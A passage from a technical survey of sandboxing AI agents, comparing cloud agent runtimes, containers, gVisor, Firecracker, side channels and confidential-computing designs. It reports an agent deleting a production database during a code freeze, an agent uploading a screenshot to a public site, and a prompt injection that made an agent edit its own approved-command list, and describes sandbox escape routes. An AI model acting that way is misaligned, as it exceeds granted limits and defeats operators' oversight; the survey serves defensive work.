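The separation depends on a session identifier that the customer's application sends with each request, and AgentCore does not check which user an identifier belongs to. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* describes the risk when an application calls AgentCore under a single identity for all its users and accepts the session identifier from the user's side. A user who supplies someone else's identifier then enters that person's session. This makes the application a confused deputy, a privileged component that someone without authority can induce to act on their behalf.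 The virtual machine still works as designed, but it has no information about which user a session belongs to. AWS recommends that the application bind identifiers to users on its own servers or, for stronger protection, call AgentCore under a separate identity for each user or group.

### The agent runtimes of AWS, Google and Microsoft

Microsoft lists model-generated code as an example of untrusted code, alongside commands submitted by users of a cloud application. It had already recommended Azure dynamic sessions for running untrusted code in "hostile multi-tenancy scenarios" when it announced them in *Public preview* (2024). GKE is Google's service for running Kubernetes, the software that distributes containers over a cluster of servers. Google Cloud warns in *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* that running model-generated code directly in a cluster poses security risks.

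The three companies use different mechanisms. AgentCore uses Firecracker. Azure sessions use Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtualization software, according to the company's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*. GKE Agent Sandbox can use gVisor, a user-space kernel that answers the sandboxed program's system calls itself so that few reach the host kernel.

| | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | GKE Agent Sandbox | Azure dynamic sessions |
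|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Firecracker microVM | Kernel-level isolation with tools such as gVisor | Hyper-V |
| What each session or sandbox has to itself | Processor share, memory and files | An environment made from the customer's template | A sandbox separate from the host and other sessions |
| What the provider looks after | MicroVM isolation, operating-system patches, network infrastructure | The controller that creates sandboxes, with its upgrades and patches | The sandboxes and their isolation |
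| What the customer looks after | Agent code, permissions, matching of users to sessions, network settings, defence against prompt injection | The template, and network rules where the task needs them | The choice of network isolation, and the identifier on each request |

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* gives the fullest account of how responsibility is divided between provider and customer. It makes the customer responsible for everything that runs inside the microVM, including a small AWS server that manages the session. If the agent interferes with that server, it can disrupt its own session but can't reach anyone else's. AWS also offers a gateway that applies policies to calls before they reach the agent, but warns that a caller who can contact the agent directly bypasses all of them. The customer therefore has to arrange complete mediation here too, by ensuring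 that every call goes through the gateway.

Credentials are the weak point in this division. AgentCore assigns each agent an execution role, a set of permissions for using other AWS services, and any code in the microVM can obtain the role's credentials. AWS advises keeping the role's permissions narrow. On Google's platform, a similar risk comes from the metadata server, an internal service that supplies credentials to programs on the network. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a tutorial on Google's developer forum, has the user write network rules that block the sandboxed code from reaching this server. Microsoft says network isolation is optional on Azure.

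AWS does let customers leave the credentials out. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, from June 2026, introduced Lambda MicroVMs, which run code from users or models and which customers can start, pause and stop. The execution role is optional for these microVMs, according to AWS's *Security and permissions*, and a microVM without one cannot use other AWS services. That includes AWS's logging service, so the operator has to collect the logs some other way.

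AgentCore does little to protect files inside its boundary from the agent. Its persistent storage records file permissions but does not enforce them, because the agent runs as the only user. In the Amp attack, hostile text made the agent edit its own list of approved commands. If an operator had run such an agent in AgentCore and marked the list read-only on persistent storage, the agent could still have edited it.

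Recent products have both widened and narrowed the trust boundary. InfoQ (2026) reported that in August 2026 AWS added a version of AgentCore that runs agents on larger servers for up to 14 days and lets several agents work together through a shared folder. AWS states that agents on the same server are not isolated from one another and must be mutually trusted. Google, by contrast, introduced Cloud Run sandboxes, which *Google Cloud puts Cloud Run sandboxes into preview* (Mitchell, 2026) describes as isolated environments inside a running application, meant to keep generated code away from the application's data and credentials.

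### The agent as an untrusted tenant

Zenla and Huang, in *The Untrusted Tenant* (2026), argue that operators should treat every agent as a cloud provider treats a customer. Like *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they put no trust in the model and rely on limits to what it can reach. A system that acts on a model's output is running untrusted code, they reason. Cloud companies have already worked out how to do that, and Zenla and Huang would reuse their controls:

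- a separate kernel for each agent
- a network closed to everything except listed addresses
- short-lived credentials for each session
- a fresh environment each time

They add that two precautions become essential with agents. Every session needs its own identity, or nobody can work out afterwards what an unpredictable program did. The boundary must also be designed as if the agent were compromised from the first request, since there is no known-good behaviour to compare it with.

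Zenla is the chief technology officer of Edera, which sells isolation and so stands to gain from the essay's recommendation to use it. The essay offers little evidence beyond microVM start-up times that strong isolation now has low overhead. Its premise about untrusted code is sound regardless of Edera's interest, and AWS, Google and Microsoft have all built products on it, though they also have a commercial interest.

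The argument matters most to companies that run agents in their own clusters, because their engineers generally trust programs that colleagues deploy, whereas a cloud provider already distrusts every workload. Zenla and Huang point out that Kubernetes by default gives workloads a token for the cluster's control interface, and that workloads can often reach a metadata server. An agent in such a cluster therefore starts with access that an intruder would first have to gain.

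Still, a tenant and an agent are alike only in some respects.

| What a provider assumes about a tenant | Does it hold for an agent? | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| It may run any program | Yes, since the model writes commands as it works | Confine the whole process, whatever tool started it |
| It may control its guest kernel | Yes, if it gains administrator rights there or finds a flaw | Give it a separate kernel and trust no check inside the guest |
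| It may attack its neighbours or the host | Yes, whether through hijacking, error or its own goals | Expect attack at every interface |
| It owns the data and keys in its space | No, they belong to users or the operator | Keep out whatever the task does not need |
| It is accountable under a contract | No, the operator is | Set limits beforehand and record actions by session |
| It distrusts the other tenants | Not reliably, because agents of one operator may cooperate | Control shared folders, memory and tools |
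| Its workload is unrelated to its neighbours' | Often not, because many agents may do the same job at once | Cap their total use of resources |
| The wisdom of its actions is its own business | No, the operator has to live with them | Check actions against the task |

Suppose the developer from the earlier example moves her coding agent into a microVM, along with the private repository and a token for the code host. If the agent takes over the guest kernel, AWS and its other customers are no worse off. But the agent can still read her source code and send it wherever the network allows, whereas a cloud tenant that did the same would be leaking its own property. Zenla and Huang rely on credentials that expire with the session, so a stolen token is useless afterward, but a session can last for hours and the agent can misuse the token until it ends. A stricter remedy is to keep the token outside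 the microVM and have a separate service use it on the agent's behalf.

Contracts also protect a provider. It can close the account of a customer who attacks others, or sue, and most customers want to avoid both. AWS's *The Shared Responsibility Model* holds the customer responsible for the security of its own code and for its access permissions. An operator can't pass that responsibility down to the agent, which has no account to lose and no money to pay damages, so logs may reveal what the agent did but won't deter it.

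Distrust between tenants also helps the provider, since each customer guards its own secrets and has no reason to accept instructions from another. Agents that belong to one operator may have the same goal, or may have read the same malicious page. If two of them can write to the same folder, each can leave instructions there that the other has no reason to refuse. Brooker's explicit channels help because the operator can list them and put a check on each. A shared working folder on one server is harder to control because the product is designed to let it be shared freely.

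Providers even rely on the difference between tenants to keep prices down. They promise more processor time than a server has, because customers seldom all want it at once. Agache and colleagues note that this works only for unrelated workloads, since many copies of one application behave like a single workload. Suppose that each of N workloads has average demand μ with standard deviation σ, and that total demand roughly follows a bell curve. To meet demand 99.99% of the time, the server needs a capacity of about

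Nμ + 3.7σ√N if the workloads are independent, and

Nμ + 3.7σN if they all rise and fall together.

If a server runs 100 workloads and the standard deviation of each one's demand is half its mean, the server needs capacity for about 1.2 times the average total demand when the workloads vary independently, and nearly 2.9 times when they rise and fall together. A company that starts 100 agents on the same job at the same time needs closer to the higher figure.

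The last assumption in the table is the hardest to replace. A provider lets a tenant delete its own database without judging whether it should. Zenla and Huang's main example is a coding agent made by Replit, which deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. No attacker was involved, so the case shows, as they argue, that access and autonomy are enough to do damage. But a virtual machine would have allowed the deletion like any other permitted request. Preventing it would have required a narrower permission or a check on the action itself. Even the narrower permission would have been hard to write if the agent's job had been to tidy up records in that database.

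### When the cloud is the adversary

All of this assumes that the provider is honest. An ordinary customer has little choice but to trust the provider, because software on the host can read the memory of any guest. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes an adversary who controls the cloud's host operating system, virtualization software, network, storage and scheduling. Its example is a company with two agents, one that analyses confidential records for compliance with the law and another that fetches documents for the first. The company wants to rent the hardware without letting the cloud operator, or anyone who has broken into the cloud, see the records.

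Confidential computing makes this possible with processors that protect a virtual machine's memory from the host's own software. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed measurement of what it has loaded, so the company can check the software before sending any secrets. The obvious design, a confidential virtual machine for each agent, has practical limits. Bodea and colleagues found that such machines took about 18 seconds to start and that a server could hold only around 500. These machines also leave the memory of graphics processors, where the language model runs, open to the host.

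Omega puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and adds graphics processors with similar protection. It restricts the agents with privilege levels that the processor enforces. A small monitor runs at the highest level. The software that starts the agents and mediates their actions runs below it, and the agents and the language model run at the lowest level, where they cannot alter anything above them. Each tool call or message to another agent must satisfy a policy that the user supplies, and Omega records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

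Lambda and Omega have almost opposite trusted computing bases. Lambda's customers trust the provider's hosts and control plane, while Omega's users trust neither and rely instead on the processor, the graphics hardware and Omega's own software. Both designs restrict the code that does the customer's work.

Attestation is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave than of how an ordinary program will. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves according to its measurement once validated, and they do not defend against its later compromise. The measurement can confirm which model and standing instructions Omega has loaded, but the agent may still obey a malicious web page, which changes neither. Omega's policy checks then have to stop any harmful action the agent attempts. Bodea and colleagues report that these checks prevented a range of attacks in MCPSecBench, a set of tests for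 a common protocol that connects agents to tools.

The protection an operator needs depends on whom she distrusts. The developer with the coding agent probably trusts AWS with her source code, since many companies already store theirs with a cloud provider, so she needs only the boundary around the agent. A hospital that runs a fixed, well-reviewed program on patient records might need only confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide the program's memory from the provider. The compliance company needs both, because its records must stay hidden from the provider and its agents read outside documents and call outside services. Confidential computing would hide an agent's memory from the provider even while the agent was leaking the records.

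Omega does not defend against physical attacks, side channels or denial of service, so whoever controls the cloud can still switch the machine off. A company may want to keep this gap so that an agent that has gone wrong can be shut down.

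## Isolating the agent's code: containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

Any code the agent runs eventually has to ask a kernel to open a file. Suppose the coding agent runs the project's tests, and a library they load tries to open the file where the developer keeps her API keys. On an unprotected Linux machine, the process gives the kernel the file's path and specifies read or write access. The kernel follows the path folder by folder, checks the permissions and, if they allow access, returns a file descriptor, a number the process uses to read the file.

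This request can do harm by naming a file that the policy forbids or by exploiting a bug in the code that handles it. A sandbox can prevent the first harm by refusing the request or making the file inaccessible. If the buggy code belongs to the host kernel, the attacker can take control of the whole machine, including the sandbox's rules. Process sandboxes, containers, user-space kernels and microVMs can all keep the key file from the library. They differ mainly in which code handles the request.

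### Sandlock: kernel rules around each command

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a sandbox for agents that run many short commands on a developer's own machine. It uses features that the Linux kernel already has, so the developer needs no administrator rights. Before a command starts, Sandlock sets up:

- Landlock rules, with which a process limits its own access to files and network ports. Sandlock lists the folders that the command may read or write, and the kernel refuses the rest.
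- A seccomp-bpf filter, which the kernel applies to every system call. The filter blocks some calls, lets most through and diverts a few.
- A supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox, which rules on the diverted calls while the kernel holds them.

When the library tries to open the key file, the kernel refuses because no Landlock rule covers that folder. If the developer has configured Sandlock to capture file changes, the supervisor also handles requests to open files. It redirects the command's writes to a separate folder, and the developer can then keep or discard the changes.

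Sandlock has Landlock check paths inside the kernel. If the supervisor checked them instead, it would have to read each path from the command's memory, and another thread of the same program could change the path after the check and before the kernel read it again. Landlock can't filter network addresses by host name, so the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. Sandlock refuses calls that neither method can handle safely.

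The supervisor is useful for rules that depend on what the agent has done so far. Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests afterwards may not. The program that embeds Sandlock can detect when the test runner starts and then withdraw network access. Sandlock can also split a task into stages joined by pipes, so that the stage with access to private data has no network access. Wang and Zheng warn that a hijacked stage can still pass hostile text down the pipe.

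Every call that Sandlock permits still runs in the host kernel, so one exploitable bug in the kernel code that handles those calls is enough to reach the host. Sandlock's trusted computing base therefore includes the host kernel, which is far larger than Sandlock's roughly 7,000 lines of code, along with the supervisor and the agent loop that starts the commands. Wang and Zheng treat kernel bugs as out of scope and recommend a microVM when hostile tenants share a machine.

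Sandlock would close the gap that Li and colleagues found between Gemini CLI's file tool and its shell, because the kernel applies the same rules to anything the shell starts. But trusting the agent loop leaves the built-in file tool unconfined, since the tool runs inside the loop and not in the confined command. To confine that tool too, the loop has to apply Landlock rules to itself, which Sandlock also supports.

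On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Docker, the most common container software, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a command from start to finish, or roughly a quarter of a second per container. An agent that ran 30 commands a minute in fresh containers would therefore wait about 8 seconds of each minute. An operator can avoid most of this delay by keeping one container open for the session, but then each command can interfere with what earlier ones left behind. A database ran as fast under Sandlock as without it, within measurement error, but at only about 76% of that speed under Docker.

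Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of what Sandlock allowed and refused, and all ten results matched the policy. The checks confirm that the rules work, but they provide little evidence of how well the rules would withstand an attacker. The measurements also come from the tool's own developers.

### Containers and the number of system calls

A Linux container uses much of the same machinery, but to package a whole service. Kernel features called namespaces give the container its own view of files, processes and network interfaces. Others, called cgroups, limit its memory and processor time, and a seccomp-bpf filter restricts its system calls. Unless the operator has shared the developer's home folder with the container, the library's request fails because the path to the key file doesn't exist in the container's file tree. As with Sandlock, the host kernel handles the request.

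According to Agache and colleagues, the filter is the most important part of this boundary. They reported in 2020 that a trivial Linux program needed 15 system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needed 224, along with 52 kinds of device-control request. An engineer who packages one known program can write a tight filter for it. A coding agent installs packages, compiles code and starts whatever tools the project uses, so its filter has to allow a number of calls closer to 224 than to 15.

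Blocking only the obscure system calls gives disproportionate protection. Research that Agache and colleagues cite found just 3% of kernel bugs in the code that programs use most, so an attacker would look in the rarely used parts. But some build tool will probably need one of the blocked calls.

gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes a program in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise". The project offers an alternative to containers of this kind, so it has a reason to put things starkly, but the description is accurate. An attacker needs one usable bug in the part of the host kernel that the filter leaves open, or one mistake in the configuration. The TCB takes in the host kernel, the runtime software that sets up the container and the settings that the operator gave it. *Tide* (2026), a study of memory use in agents' microVMs, reports that cloud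 platforms give each agent its own microVM because a container with a shared kernel is too weak a boundary between tenants.

### gVisor's two layers

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, runs on the host as an ordinary process and reimplements the Linux system calls, along with file systems and a network stack. The developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors behind kernel exploits.

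When the library tries to open the key file, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry handles it. To open a file on the host, the Sentry sends a request to a helper process, the Gofer, which manages the container's files and returns a file descriptor. The key file isn't among those files, so the Gofer has no descriptor to return. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry can't open host files itself unless gVisor is running in directfs mode.

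The Sentry handles many system calls without calling the host. For example, when a program requests its own process ID, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps for the sandbox. For other calls, the Sentry makes its own host call, such as a read from a file that is already open, but it never forwards the program's call with the program's arguments.

A request that exploits a bug therefore reaches the Sentry's code first. An attacker who takes over the Sentry controls a process that is limited to a short list of host calls and generally can't start programs or open network connections. To escape the sandbox, the attacker needs a second bug, in the host's own defences. The Sentry shares no code with Linux, so one bug is unlikely to defeat both. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* accordingly treats control of the Sentry as a notable bug but not an escape.

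It is harder to say what belongs in gVisor's TCB. The host kernel, the Gofer and the runtime that starts the sandbox do. The Sentry does not under a strict definition, because its failure alone does not expose the host. But an operator who chose gVisor to avoid depending on the host kernel alone is also relying on the Sentry.

The drawback of a second kernel is that a program can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks. This has become less of an obstacle for agents. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents in gVisor, along with Chrome, language models on graphics processors, and Docker. The post is a demonstration on gVisor's own site, and they had to work around one incompatibility with how a Docker tool sets up network names.

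gVisor's documentation is of two minds about virtual machines. The introduction calls them the gold standard of isolation, at a steep cost in resources. The security model warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer, because the code that emulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and often runs without a sandbox of its own. Firecracker partly answers this objection, since it emulates few devices and AWS sandboxes the process that does it.

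The security model also includes the warning that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture". An attacker doesn't need to break the sandbox if they can reach a vulnerable service on the host over the network, or if the operator has given the sandbox access to the service that starts containers on the host. gVisor's vulnerability policy does not count the second case as a flaw in gVisor.

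Something similar but harmless happened in Perot and Chen's demonstration. They asked an agent for a screenshot of a web page, but its chat interface could not display the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a public image-hosting site and replied with the link. The page was gVisor's public website, so nothing leaked, but the agent could have done the same with a picture of a confidential document. gVisor worked as designed, because the agent had permission to use the network.

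### Firecracker and the virtual disk

In a Firecracker microVM, the guest kernel handles the whole request. It looks up the path on a virtual disk, which doesn't contain the key file. When the guest needs data that isn't in its memory, it requests a numbered block of that disk, and the Firecracker process reads the corresponding part of a file on the host. The host never receives the library's path or its request to open a file.

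Agache and colleagues chose this arrangement for security. Sharing a host folder with the guest would have exposed the host's file-system code, which is large and complex.

To escape to the host, an attacker who has taken over the guest kernel still needs a bug in Firecracker's device emulation or in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that operates the processor's virtualization features. A bug in KVM could be worse, because KVM runs in the host kernel, outside the jailer that confines Firecracker.

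AWS wrote a new VMM, Firecracker, to reduce the amount of code at this boundary. In 2020 the usual choice was QEMU, which had over 1.4 million lines of code and could emulate more than 40 devices. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines and emulated little more than a network card, a disk and a serial port. Both also relied on KVM, which had about 120,000 lines, so replacing QEMU cut the total virtualization code from about 1.5 million lines to 170,000, a reduction of almost 90%.

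The rest of the host kernel remains in the TCB because Firecracker leaves scheduling, memory management and access to the physical disk to Linux. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the TCB larger, but they preferred reusing parts that engineers had tested for decades to writing new ones. The design is still far from meeting Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse.

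Firecracker's 2020 design figures were a startup time under 125 milliseconds, less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead per microVM, and up to 150 new microVMs a second on one host. In the team's tests, memory overhead was about 3 megabytes, compared with 131 for QEMU. Disk access was the weak point. Firecracker managed about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, though the team expected to improve this. Compatibility was good because the guest runs an unmodified Linux kernel, and the team had found no software that failed to run except programs that needed particular hardware.

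On a laptop, a developer using a microVM usually wants to see the agent's edits in her own editor. Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents in microVMs, therefore shares her working folder with the agent by default and lets the agent change it directly, according to Docker. Firecracker's designers had avoided this kind of shared folder. The agent could alter a build script that the developer later runs on the host with all her permissions, even if the virtual machine works as designed. Docker offers a safer option that makes the original repository read-only and gives the agent a private copy.

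### What isolation costs in agent use

Current start-up figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the options. Wang and Zheng list about 200 milliseconds for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker, but their own timings covered only Sandlock, Docker and unprotected commands. *Firecracker Sandbox*, part of the documentation for Kubernetes Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for running agents, gives roughly 125 milliseconds for a Firecracker sandbox. This matches the 2020 design figure and may come from it. The full wait is longer, and in *Running Agents on Kubernetes with Agent Sandbox*, Kubernetes (2026) puts the overhead of starting a new pod, its basic unit of one or more containers, at about a second.

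The guest's software can also affect startup time more than the VMM does. Agache and colleagues found that Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to start than the stripped-down kernel they recommended.

Providers now avoid much of this by skipping the boot. For its Lambda MicroVMs, AWS starts a customer's application once, saves a snapshot of the running environment, and launches later microVMs from that snapshot. *The Warm Sandbox Pool* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, collects timings that are mostly companies' claims about their own products: about 3 milliseconds at the median to restore a snapshot on an older AWS service, under 90 milliseconds for a new sandbox at Daytona, and around 300 milliseconds for Fly.io to save and restore a machine.

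The other method is to keep a pool of sandboxes ready. Agache and colleagues give the average pool size that this requires:

pool size = sandboxes created per second × seconds to create one

A service that needs 8 new sandboxes a second has to keep one in reserve if each takes 125 milliseconds to create, and 8 if each takes a second. Fast creation therefore saves money even when users never wait for it, because idle sandboxes take up memory. Demand comes in bursts, so an operator who sizes the reserve for average demand will sometimes run out.

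Once the agent is running, the model is usually the slowest part. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. gVisor also made sequential file reads take about 20 to 40% longer, which the paper describes as unimportant because its agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. The delay might be noticeable for a coding agent that compiles a large project, because it reads thousands of files between replies.

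For a developer, the bigger drawback of a sandbox may be that her tools stop working. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of what a user could do inside five microVM sandboxes for coding agents. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19, and SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru passed 12. SideKernel's developers wrote the tests, and they caution that the result does not generalise and that the products have different purposes. Shuru, for example, is meant for an agent that stays on the host and runs only its tools in the sandbox. Still, even the best two products each failed four tests, and a developer who keeps meeting such failures may go back to running the agent under her own account.

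### Side channels

A program can sometimes learn a secret without opening any file. Programs that share a processor share its caches and internal buffers, so one program's activity affects how quickly another runs. Processors also guess which instructions will come next and run them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces of it in the cache. A side-channel attack recovers secrets from these timing differences and traces.

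None of the four designs can block this attack, because the program only computes and measures time and so makes no reference, in Anderson's terms, for a monitor to check. gVisor intercepts system calls and certain memory events but otherwise lets the program use the processor freely.

Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, ran known microarchitectural attacks against Firecracker with various combinations of defences switched on. The microVM itself added negligible protection, and nearly all the protection came from the host and guest kernels and the processor's microcode. One attack worked inside a Firecracker microVM but not directly on the host. Some leaks persisted even with AWS's recommended countermeasures.

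AWS replied that additional measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker alone does not protect against these attacks, and planned to update its advice to other users. Agache and colleagues had similarly written in 2020 that no single layer can stop all such attacks. They had advised operators to stop microVMs from sharing identical memory pages, and to turn off the feature that lets two programs use one processor core at the same time.

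These leaks are specific to the processors and kernels of 2023, but the dependence on other layers is part of the design. According to its documentation, gVisor likewise relies on the host kernel and hardware to protect against side channels. An operator who uses gVisor or Firecracker therefore still has to keep the host machines up to date.

An operator can also decide which agents share a core. Weissman and colleagues note that traditional cloud providers can assign long-lived virtual machines to separate cores, but that this works poorly for short functions, because providers earn money by packing many of them together. Preventing programs from using a core at the same time reduces a processor's computing power by up to 30%, and attackers and victims may still take turns on the same core. Agents that work for hours are more like long-lived virtual machines, so an operator could reasonably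 pay for separate cores or machines if the data is sensitive enough. A developer with one agent on her laptop has less to arrange, but the agent still shares the processor with her browser and password manager.

### One interface, several kinds of isolation

Kubernetes Agent Sandbox provides a common interface to different kinds of isolation, so an operator can use containers for testing, gVisor for most agents and microVMs for the most sensitive ones without rewriting her software for each. Its *Overview* describes the project as an orchestrator that creates, pauses, resumes and deletes sandboxes but leaves the isolation to other software.

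The main object in the interface is a Sandbox, a single long-running environment with a fixed network name and optional storage that survives a restart. An administrator writes a template that fixes the settings, and a controller can keep a pool of sandboxes ready. A developer's program submits a claim and receives a sandbox from the pool.

The `runtimeClassName` field in the configuration determines how the agent is isolated. If the administrator sets it to gVisor, the Sentry handles the agent's system calls. If she sets it to Kata Containers, each sandbox runs in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, as Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* explains. Kata can use Firecracker as its VMM. In Red Hat's version, developers also request a sandbox and the platform's administrator chooses the isolation technology (Esposito and Freimann, 2026, *Red Hat build of Agent Sandbox*).

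Agent Sandbox's *Build Agents in a Safer Environment* claims that its interface "fully decouples" running the code from isolating it. This is true of the commands a developer's program sends, but the choice between gVisor and Kata still matters to the developer in other ways. Kata needs virtualization hardware and gVisor doesn't, some programs may run in only one of them, and the two have different trusted computing bases.

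The word "sandbox" can also mislead, because a developer who asks for a Sandbox can't tell from the name what kind of isolation she will get. The simplest example in the project's overview specifies an image to run but no runtime. Kubernetes then uses the cluster's default runtime, which normally runs an ordinary container that shares the host kernel.

This puts the configuration in the TCB, together with the control software that acts on it. Agent Sandbox's documentation describes a policy that checks every sandbox's settings at creation and rejects those that break the rules, including settings in the helper containers that run before the main one. In its example of a compliant configuration, the sandbox runs under gVisor, does not use the host's network and does not receive the token for the cluster's control interface. An operator who relies on gVisor or Kata should enforce such a policy,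 because a sandbox runs without the chosen isolation if one field is left out.

The table compares the four designs on one machine. None of them prevents the agent from misusing any access the operator has granted.

| Design | Shares the host kernel? | TCB that protects the host | Cost | Compatibility | Threats out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Yes | Host kernel, supervisor, agent loop | About 5 ms per command | Common build tools, once the developer grants their temporary folders; needs Linux 6.12 or later | Kernel bugs, side channels, deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources |
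| Linux container | Yes | Host kernel, container runtime, configuration | About a quarter of a second per start in Wang and Zheng's test | Most Linux software, though a tight filter breaks some of it | Bugs in the kernel calls that the filter permits, side channels |
| gVisor | No, but the Sentry makes a limited set of host calls | Host kernel, Gofer, container runtime, with the Sentry as a first barrier | 2–5 ms per new connection and 20–40% on sequential reads in *Caging the Agents* | Programs that use only the Linux features the Sentry reimplements | Side channels, attacks on the software that starts the sandbox |
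| Firecracker | No, each guest has its own | Processor, host kernel with KVM, Firecracker, jailer | Under 125 ms to start and under 5 MB of memory (2020) | Nearly all Linux software, but not Windows or programs that need special hardware | Side channels through power use or temperature; attacks through shared caches and buffers are in scope, but the defence depends on the kernels and the processor |

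## What stays outside the sandbox: the agent loop, credentials and records

A microVM around the coding agent protects the developer's laptop, but not a code-host token that she has copied into the microVM. A stronger microVM would not help, because the token is inside the boundary with the agent.

To decide where a component belongs, an operator can consider what would follow if hostile code in the sandbox read or rewrote it. A ruined copy of the repository is easy to replace, but a rewritten list of permitted commands changes the policy. By this test, infrastructure has to include:

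- the policy, and the program that checks requests against it
- credentials that work outside the sandbox
- the software that creates sandboxes and connects them to the network
- the logs and saved snapshots that the operator will need when something has gone wrong
- any grader, meaning a program whose verdict on the agent's work someone will act on

The agent loop is harder to place. It reads text that an attacker may have written, which is a reason to confine it, but in many products it also holds the model API key, the permission rules and the transcript, all of which need protection.

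### Three places for the agent loop

The simplest arrangement puts the loop and its tools in one sandbox. The project's tests and libraries then run beside the loop, usually under the same user account. Hostile code among them can read the loop's keys, change its settings, add false entries to its transcript and switch off its approval prompts, so the operator can't rely on any check inside the loop. The advantage is that the loop's parser, which turns the model's text into tool calls, stays out of the trusted computing base (TCB), and an attacker who exploits a bug in it is still confined by the sandbox. The TCB instead includes the parsers in the proxy and control software outside, which have to handle whatever comes out of the sandbox, much as Lambda's control plane handles replies from a customer's microVM.

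The loop can instead run outside the sandbox, on the developer's laptop or the operator's server, and send commands into it. Hostile test code can return false results, but it can't reach the loop's keys, settings or transcript. However, the loop's parser is now part of the trusted computing base (TCB), because it turns text that an attacker may have shaped into actions on the trusted side. The code that reads tool results is also part of the TCB.

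Some tools may also run outside the sandbox. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design rules for agent loops, warns that tools running inside the loop's own process, such as those that read, search or upload files, are not confined by a sandbox that wraps only the commands the loop starts. It therefore requires the loop to hide the usual locations of login details from commands and every built-in file tool, in every mode, a rule it says its own harness does not yet meet. The catalogue's test, which any vendor can run, is to try a hidden file's path, spelled three ways, in every tool argument that accepts a path and confirm that the loop refuses or asks.

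In the third arrangement, the loop and the tools run in separate sandboxes. Hostile test code can't reach the loop's keys, and an attacker who exploits the loop's parser gains only the loop's sandbox, though that still holds the conversation and perhaps the model key. From there the attacker can send any command to the tools, but a hijacked model could do that anyway. The component that passes messages between the two sandboxes becomes part of the TCB. It can accept only a short, fixed format, which is much easier to parse safely than free text. This arrangement requires a second sandbox per session and file tools that work across the sandbox boundary.

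| Where the loop runs | What hostile code among the tools can read | What it can alter or forge | Parser that joins the TCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tools' sandbox | Repository, transcript, the loop's keys and settings | All of these, plus approvals and the loop's reports | Proxy and control software that receive requests from the sandbox |
| Outside, sending commands in | Repository and the commands it receives | Repository and tool results | The loop's parser of model output, and its reader of tool results |
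| In a sandbox of its own | Repository and the commands it receives | Repository and tool results | The component that passes messages between the sandboxes |

The same product can use more than one of these arrangements. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* covers containers, gVisor and virtual machines, and in all of those configurations Claude Code runs inside the boundary. Claude Code also has a sandbox mode for shell commands, which leaves the loop outside. An operator therefore has to check the configuration to know where the loop runs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, reports that agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a snapshot of the files, network restrictions and resource limits. Under that description, the tools run inside the sandbox, but the loop could run inside or outside it.

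The developer's agent loop probably belongs inside the sandbox, because it is a large program whose parser she can't verify. She can make its exposure there tolerable by keeping valuable keys out of it.

### Moving the checks out and leaving the loop in

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's OpenShell, a runtime for agents, keeps credentials and control of network connections outside the sandbox. The agent's loop, tools and model client run inside it. Users deal only with a gateway outside, where they create agents and supply policies and credentials. For each agent, the gateway starts a supervisor, also outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to open a network connection, a small helper process in the sandbox intercepts the system call and forwards it to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the policy, adds any credentials, opens the real connection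 and relays the data. Hostile code might take over the helper, so OpenShell also blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

This works until the agent escapes from the sandbox into the operating system around it. If the supervisor runs on the same host and only the host's software protects it, the escaped agent can change the policy and the logs. An operator could put the agent and supervisor together in one confidential virtual machine, but that hides them from the host and leaves the supervisor exposed to the agent. Abdollahi's team gives each its own confidential virtual machine and connects the agent's machine only to the supervisor's. An agent that takes over its own kernel still has to send every file and network request through the supervisor. If it finds another way onto the network, it won't have the user's credentials, because those never left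 the supervisor's machine.

The prototype ran on a development board that approximates the intended processors. File access and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect little effect on typical agent tasks. That is plausible for a coding agent that spends its time waiting for the model, but less so for one that downloads large datasets. The TCB no longer includes the host, but it does include the complete kernel of the supervisor's machine and the firmware beneath it.

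### Files that the loop obeys later

Even when the loop and the agent's code run on different machines, the agent can influence the loop by writing a file that the loop later acts on. Writing the file looks like ordinary work.

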